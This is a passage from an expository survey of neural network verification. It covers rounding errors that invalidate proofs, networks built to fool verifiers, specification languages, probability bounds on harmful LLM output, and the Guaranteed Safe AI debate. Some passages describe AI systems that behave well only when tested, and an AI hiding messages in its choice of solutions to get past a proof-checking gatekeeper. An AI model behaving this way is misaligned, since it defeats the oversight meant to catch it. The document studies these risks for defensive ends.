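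This completes the definition of the query language, but someone still has to write the network theory for ONNX. Until then, solver developers can disagree on which function an ONNX file describes, even if they agree exactly on what a query means for a given function.

### Network A in 32-bit arithmetic

The most common source of such disagreement is rounding. Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Small numbers therefore lie close together and large ones far apart. Around 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers differ by 8, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. As a result,

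(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

This is enough to make Network A give a wrong answer, even though it provably computes the maximum of any two real numbers. At (1, −10⁸), its first hidden neuron should be 1 + 10⁸ but rounds to 10⁸. The second is 0 and the third is 10⁸, so the output is 10⁸ + 0 − 10⁸ = 0 instead of 1. With the inputs swapped, at (−10⁸, 1), the hidden values are 0, 1 and 0, and the output is 1, which is correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, Network A therefore does not always compute the maximum, and it is not permutation invariant.

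The size of the rounding error depends on the input region. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, rounding can change the output by at most about 0.00000006, so the specification holds with a tolerance of 0.0000001. The exact specification still fails, because the last binary digit of the output is wrong for some inputs in that region.

Architectures that are symmetric by design have the same problem. For example, a network that adds three inputs from left to right returns 0 for (1, −10⁸, 10⁸) but 1 for the shifted list (−10⁸, 10⁸, 1). Swapping the first two inputs never changes the result, because a + b and b + a round to the same number, so only the shift test would reveal the problem.

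An attention layer without positional information is permutation equivariant in exact arithmetic. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that in floating-point arithmetic, with suitable weights, rounding lets such a layer detect the order of all its inputs from the third onwards, provided that the inputs are distinct. The theorem concerns weights chosen for this purpose, so it does not imply that trained transformers do the same.

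### The type "real"

In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user who wants an answer about the deployed computation declares a type such as `float32`. A user who declares `real` instead lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, and acknowledges that the result may be wrong for the program that actually runs. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout. Roy and colleagues included `real` because many existing solvers reason this way, and excluding them all from the standard would have been as undesirable as ignoring the problem.

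The choice of type can reverse the correct answer. A query for an input at which Network A's output differs from the maximum is "unsatisfiable" for `real` but "satisfiable" for `float32`, with (1, −10⁸) as a counterexample.

Other types can't be mixed freely either. VNN-LIB 2.0 rejects a comparison between a 16-bit and a 32-bit number, even though converting the 16-bit number would be harmless. It would normally accept 0.5 as a `float32` but not as a 32-bit integer.

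### Proofs that fail in the deployed network

Rounding can invalidate a proof even for a single activation function. SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at roughly 15.00000286. At the second input, the denominator is just above 16, where the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers doubles, and it rounds up. The resulting error is larger than the true function's rise between the two inputs, which is only about 0.00000001.

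Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for counterexamples to whole-network proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They changed the brightness of a picture until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then took the version of that picture, within the permitted change, that came closest to being misclassified, and altered it by tiny random amounts until the real program gave a different class. They tried 64 pictures on five implementations of the network's convolutions and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Thirty-two of the successes involved a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors than the other four.

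These pictures lie almost exactly on the boundary of what the verifier could prove, so a more cautious method might be safe. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that computes in exact fractions. For each pair of classes, the certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the lead of one class over the other can change as the input changes. If the chosen class leads every other class by more than L · ε, using the L for that pair, no input within distance ε of the original can change the answer. L is usually larger than necessary, which leaves some room for rounding errors.

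For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the distances people normally use. The result changed when Murray added a million to each neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it loses the small digits, just as Network A does at (1, −10⁸). The altered network still classified 98.33% of test pictures correctly. The certifier declared 9,549 of 10,000 pictures robust, and 24 of these had a counterexample. In a similar experiment with colour pictures, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

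Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can build networks that behave normally on one system but misclassify almost everything on another that uses a different precision or adds numbers in a different order. None of the verifiers they tested caught every such network. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would apply to a network computed with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds.

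The published cases suggest that rounding rarely matters for an ordinary network with small internal values and a specification that holds with some margin. It matters much more when the network comes from someone who may want to deceive the verifier.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

To be sound for a deployed network, a verifier has to account for how that network does its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound if the deployment always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployment. ONNX files don't record the order. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the order can also change from run to run when many processors work in parallel, and that some software chooses between convolution methods at run time.

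One option is to verify the code that implements a network, written in a language such as C, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

Murray instead adds a term to the Lipschitz check. The lead must now exceed L · ε + D, where D limits how far rounding can move the lead anywhere within distance ε. The bound can be tightened before deployment by measuring a run in 64-bit arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that are both correctly classified and certified, for this method and for ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that handles rounding in networks of this size:

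| Pictures | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The ERAN figures for 32-bit arithmetic are too favorable because they come from a modified version that undercounts some rounding errors. The two tools also allow different sets of changes to an image, so the fairest comparison is how much each tool loses between its two columns. Neither tool loses anything in 64-bit arithmetic.

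Murray's method so far covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions cause no rounding of their own, a condition that ReLU meets but sigmoid does not. It also assumes that every operation follows the standard rounding rules, which may not be true on special hardware. Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic throughout.

Networks that compute with integers avoid part of the problem, since the order of integer additions doesn't affect the sum unless a number grows too large to store. But they need different verification methods.

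### From metres to normalised inputs

A specification can also go wrong because the network doesn't receive the quantities that people care about. Developers usually rescale inputs before passing them to a network, so a distance in metres becomes a number between 0 and 1. The safety argument is then about metres while the solver's query is about rescaled numbers, and someone has to connect the two. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) calls this difficulty the embedding gap.

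Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a cross-wind that changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A small network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The network must satisfy

|c + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever s and s′ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

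This keeps the car on the road forever. In the model, the next position is twice the current position minus the previous one, plus c and the change in the wind. Using readings in place of positions introduces an error of at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, it is on the road at the next one and, by induction, at every later step.

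But the network receives n = (s + 4)/8 and n′ = (s′ + 4)/8. The bounds of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the specification is violated when c + 16n − 8n′ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. An expert on cars could hardly check these numbers by eye.

In the Vehicle language, the user writes the condition in metres, along with the rescaling formula. The compiler generates the rescaled queries, one for each kind of violation, and sends them to Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a training objective that penalises violations, although training on this objective does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification.

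Vehicle users write "for all" directly and leave the negation to the compiler, but they still can't verify more than Marabou supports. Vehicle's manual page *Verifying a specification* gives surjectivity, `forall y . exists x . f x == y`, as an example of a property with alternating quantifiers that the tool rejects. CAISAR, a similar platform, can send one specification to many verifiers, but Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap.

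Rescaling is easy to specify because it is a linear formula, but yes-or-no inputs are harder. If a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, an exact query must restrict the input to 0 or 1, and each such "or" makes verification slower. The usual shortcut is to allow any value from 0 to 1, but a counterexample may then contain a value like 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

### What proof assistants check

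The argument about the car combines a fact about a network with an induction over time. Verifiers such as Marabou can't do the induction, but proof assistants such as Agda, Rocq and Lean can, because they check proofs about almost any mathematical object. However, proof assistants work poorly on large networks. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons.

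In Agda, the proof of road safety treats the network as an unknown function and assumes only that it satisfies the 1.25 condition. Marabou verifies that condition, and Vehicle passes the result to Agda. Vehicle also stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and Agda rejects the proof until Vehicle has verified the new network.

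*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extended this from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four. In Rocq, it also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely in a continuous-time model. Automated tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings can usually guarantee safety only for a limited period.

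Proofs of this kind still assume that Marabou is correct and that the network computes with real numbers. Marabou can produce a proof certificate that a simpler program can check. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may also make rounding errors. Another checker, written in Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

Proof assistants can also check the definitions and theory behind the tools. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition of VNN-LIB 2.0 in Agda, which exposes inconsistencies that are easy to miss in prose and gives developers a formal definition to use when proving their solvers correct. Vehicle's developers used Agda to prove that its compiler produces the right queries, though the proof doesn't cover the export to proof assistants.

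Murray's theory of rounding is formalized in Rocq, but a separate Python program, which nobody has proved correct, issues the certificates. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements by hand, much as Brunck and colleagues did for their Lean proof.

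## Tasks that have no exact definition

The classifier from the first section that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, and it also satisfies most other partial specifications. Suppose a network returns the same output c for every input. Invariance, robustness and fairness require the outputs for two related inputs to agree, and here both outputs are c. Monotonicity requires y ≤ y′, which holds because c ≤ c. If c has the same number in every position, the network is also permutation equivariant. Combining these specifications doesn't rule out such a network, because it satisfies all of them at once.

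To rule it out, a specification needs some information about right answers. A formula supplies this information for the maximum, and a trusted network supplies it for equivalence. For perception and language, it usually comes from people who label examples.

### What labels and proofs miss

A network that gives every picture the same label classifies 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, because the ten classes are equally common, so any accuracy threshold above 10% excludes it. But a network with high accuracy may still fail on slightly altered pictures. Certified accuracy therefore counts a picture only if the network classifies it correctly and a proof shows that the label stays the same throughout a small region around it.

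These regions are usually too small to contain any new picture. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten 1 from a test set, which differs from the most similar training picture by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But changing that training picture by at most 0.2 per pixel made the network answer "8", so a robustness specification that holds around the training picture can't cover the test picture. Even the two most similar pictures of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest change that the 2021 verification competition allowed.

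A picture that a user submits is as new to the network as a test picture, so proofs about known pictures don't cover it. The evidence that the network will classify it correctly is still statistical, and applies only if the picture comes from the same kind of source as the test set.

### Describing the inputs that occur

One could instead try to prove a property for every input the network will receive in use, a set researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and it doesn't matter how a network classifies static, so a specification that covers every combination is too strict. The usual substitute, a small region around each training input, leaves out nearly every new picture.

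Seshia and colleagues count assumptions about the inputs as a separate kind of specification. Their survey sorts the properties of neural networks into ten kinds. Five are robustness, input-output relations, invariance under changes that don't affect meaning, monotonicity and fairness. The other five concern the system containing the network, the distribution of the network's inputs, the thoroughness of its tests, its behaviour over time and the algorithm that trains it.

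For perception, they suggest describing scenes instead of pixels. Let s be a list of facts about a road scene, such as the position of each car and pedestrian, and let R be a program that draws the scene as a picture R(s). Robustness then means that if two scenes s and s′ are similar, the network gives similar answers for R(s) and R(s′). Moving a pedestrian by a few centimetres is a small change in the scene, even if it changes many pixels a lot. The wildfire example in an earlier section uses a simple version of this idea, in which only the fire's intensity varies. A proof of this kind covers only pictures that R can draw, so it may not cover a real photograph with glare or dirt on the lens.

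The whole system is often easier to specify than the network inside it. For a car with automatic emergency braking, Seshia and colleagues write

always (if the car is moving, its distance to every obstacle is more than Δ),

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. This sentence doesn't mention pixels. To verify the network separately, however, someone must work out what it has to do for the car to keep its distance. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on the network's inputs from such a requirement, but these only indicate where to look for counterexamples and do not amount to a specification of the network.

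### Using a second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the missing definition with another network. Suppose f is a network that drives a car, and the car must slow down at stop signs. One trains a separate network g to recognise stop signs, and the specification becomes:

for every picture x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

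Both networks have fixed weights, so this is an ordinary statement about them. Xie and colleagues adapted Marabou to check such statements. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish specification networks as references.

Errors in g become errors in the specification. If g fails to detect a faded stop sign, the specification does not require the car to slow down for it. If g classifies random noise as a stop sign, the verifier may report a counterexample that no camera would record. An error that both networks share is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds although the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different architecture. Even if g is perfect, a constant network that always brakes still satisfies the specification.

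They tested the idea on very small networks. For each of ten handwritten digits and ten traffic signs, they trained g to recognise that class and required f to choose the class whenever g detected it. The verifier proved this for every traffic-sign network, which they attribute to the pictures' low resolution (16 by 16 pixels). For the digits, it found counterexamples in all cases but one, where it ran out of time. The traffic-sign proofs are hard to interpret without knowing how reliable each g is. If some g never detected its class, the specification would be true of every f.

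A specification network can also stand in for the data manifold. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct inputs better when they resemble the training data, so the specification applies only to inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs to within a distance ε. Without this restriction, when they searched for digits that a network classified with low confidence, they found no counterexamples that resembled the real data, and many looked like random noise. Adding the autoencoder gave counterexamples that they found much more meaningful. But a small reconstruction error does not guarantee a realistic picture, because a network that copied its input would reconstruct noise perfectly and so exclude nothing.

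### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues define the input region by an activation pattern, which lists some hidden neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. In Network A, for example, the pattern "first neuron on, third neuron off" describes all inputs with x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0, and the network outputs x₁ for all of them. Such a region can be very large and need not be centred on any known input.

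To find a pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues ran a network on all training pictures of a 1. They listed a neuron as on if it was on for at least a share δ of these pictures, and as off if it was on for at most a share 1 − δ. The table shows how many test pictures follow the resulting pattern:

| δ | Of 1,135 pictures of a 1 | Of the pictures of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
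| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the lists, so fewer pictures follow the pattern. With δ = 1, the pattern fits almost every picture of a 1, but Marabou found inputs that follow it and that the network classifies as other digits. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. This proof covers 84% of the test pictures of a 1, whereas regions around training pictures had covered none. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, though it is often read as a result for the whole data set of digits because the paper's abstract words it that way.

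On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues combined patterns with an ordinary limit on how much each pixel may change. They used seven pictures for which the 2021 competition had produced counterexamples. With δ = 0.9, Marabou proved three of them robust at a limit of 0.12, about ten times larger than before. Each proof excludes only one wrong class, and only for altered pictures that follow the pattern.

Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the pattern depends on what the network has learned. If the network misclassifies certain 7s as 1s, those 7s may follow the pattern too, and the proof would still succeed. A network that always outputs "1" satisfies the specification for any pattern. Retraining changes what each neuron does, so the pattern has to be found again.

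*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for the smallest patterns that are enough for a proof. Removing a neuron from a pattern never shrinks the set of inputs the pattern covers.

Other researchers generate specifications that do not refer to hidden neurons. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from existing algorithms for tasks such as controlling internet congestion. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and an expert can judge whether they make sense. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications directly from data. Both methods save people from writing specifications by hand, but they still need a source of correct answers. For recognising dogs, the only reference algorithms themselves come from training, and labelled pictures contain only the answers that people have already given.

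### Probabilities for language models

Some requirements on language models are easy to state exactly. For example, reordering the answer options must not change which one the model picks. Requirements on what a model writes are harder to state exactly, partly because the same prompt can lead to different responses. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

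A specification can limit the probability of an unacceptable response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines "unacceptable" through an oracle, a program that reads a complete response and returns pass or fail. The oracle may search for a particular string, check code for security flaws or query another language model that runs without randomness. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen oracle.

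BEAVER computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability P that a response passes. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1. The response ends after A with probability 0.9 and after B with probability 0.8. The complete response "A" has probability 0.63, and "B" has probability 0.16. If "A" passes and "B" fails, P is at least 0.63 and at most 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The gap of 0.21 is the total probability of the responses that BEAVER has not yet examined.

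At each step, the tool extends the most probable partial response it has not yet resolved. This is the same branch and bound method, applied to partial responses instead of combinations of ReLU cases. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. They apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, so a developer who changes how the model selects tokens needs new bounds.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if P is below a chosen threshold. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did, while running the model fewer times. Proving that a prompt is safe can be much harder. If the threshold is 99%, the tool has to find passing responses whose probabilities add up to at least 99%, and the number of possible responses grows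 exponentially with their length. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also gives formal bounds on the probability of harmful output for one fixed prompt.

For a range of prompts, the guarantee becomes statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled prompts from a collection of adversarial contexts, which are instructions meant to make the model misbehave, and verified each one. For every model and task, they report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these contexts are risky.

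Such a result also depends on the choice of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for specifying this choice, in which a graph describes how to assemble random prompts from smaller parts. *Lumos* reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This number, too, is a statistical bound for particular distributions of prompts, and ordinary users might see a much lower rate.

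If the oracle is itself a trained model, its error rate also matters. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for models that judge other models' responses, including responses to attempts to bypass safety training. The guarantee holds for one combination of response-writing model, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of prompts. Changing any of these requires recomputing the guarantee on a sample from the new combination, with labels that again come from outside the logic.

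The constant-network problem arises here too. A model that refuses every request with the same sentence never leaks an email address or writes insecure code, so a developer must also measure whether a model is useful.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Whether a response does harm depends on what happens after the model gives it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose to prove statements about a system's effects on the world. Their approach has three components:

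- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

The car in a cross-wind from the previous section is a small example. The world model describes the car's motion and limits how fast the wind can change. The specification is that the car stays on the road, and Marabou and Agda together act as the verifier. If the wind changes faster than the model allows and blows the car off the road, the proof is still correct, but the world model was wrong.

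Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results are also reliable only if the system meets similar situations in use, which may not happen if the system itself changes the world or if it recognises tests and behaves well only during them. The paper compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

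Harm is hard to formalise in general, but philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions, and a narrower definition may be enough for a particular use. A developer can also require a system to avoid harm under several definitions at once, in case one of them is inadequate.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

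Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero. A specification may allow a small probability of harm as long as someone can prove a limit on it. This answers the objection that the proposal promises certainty, but the limit is only as reliable as the world model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, defends the use of imperfect models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a world model needn't predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that can happen. For example, a model can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. If the specification holds for every temperature below 50, the proof is valid for the real system too. A monitor can compare the model with measurements while the system runs, and switch to a simpler,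 safer controller if they disagree.

This is the same idea as bounding a network's output from above and below, and it has the same weakness. The interval bounds for Network A were valid but too wide to prove that its output never exceeds 1. Similarly, a world model in which anything can happen is valid, but one can't prove anything useful with it. The approach works for a given problem only if someone can find a model wide enough to be valid and narrow enough to prove the specification.

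The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson takes the specification to be that no sequence the machine produces can harm people. He argues that precisely predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

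Ammann answers with a cruder test. A virus must enter a cell to infect it, so one could block the sequence of any virus whose proteins might help it through the membrane of a human cell. A model this cautious would also block some useful gene therapies. It also wouldn't cover everything that people mean by harm. For example, Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA.

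Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, suggests an even simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. A program can check this exactly, without any model of the human body. But the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. The board would have to judge whether the sequences on it are safe, much as a person judges how to label a test picture.

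Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model and a specification only move the difficulty elsewhere, because someone must still show that they match reality. He would rather researchers spend that time listing what could go wrong and examining each threat directly. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to reason about formally.

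Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that the proposal doesn't depend on them. The AI system can be a black box if something between it and the world checks each action before it takes effect. Omohundro describes such a gatekeeper: the AI must submit a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof takes little compute, even when finding it was hard. An intelligent system might still hide a harmful message in its choice among several correct solutions. To prevent this, Ammann would also require a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI can only give that answer or none.

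Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It is better suited to power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, and she thinks securing those would still make society less vulnerable to dangerous AI. A commenter who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted finds this frustrating. The commenter writes that its advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that it is important. The objection is fair to the extent that people want AI for open-ended work with language, where Ammann offers no specification, but it doesn't affect the case for a gatekeeper on a power grid.

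Ammann also expects AI to make world models and specifications much easier to write. Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs, but thinks modelling and specification are the harder part. AI systems have since become very good at formal proofs, as the Lean proof by Brunck and colleagues shows. But that theorem had an exact statement before anyone proved it, so its proof is little evidence of how well AI can define harm.

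### An exact definition that no general system can meet

Some definitions of safety are precise but too strict. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The paper proves that no system can be all three.

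A program built to contradict the system illustrates the conflict. The program queries the system about whether the program itself will ever stop. It runs forever if the system answers "yes", and stops if the system answers "no" or declines to answer. Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so a safe system has to decline, and the program then stops. A person who trusts the system to be safe can work this out and correctly answer "yes", but the system can't give that answer without making it false.

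The result depends on the words "never" and "always". A system could fail only on puzzles about itself and still be extremely capable, or make a false claim once in a billion answers and still be safe enough for most purposes.
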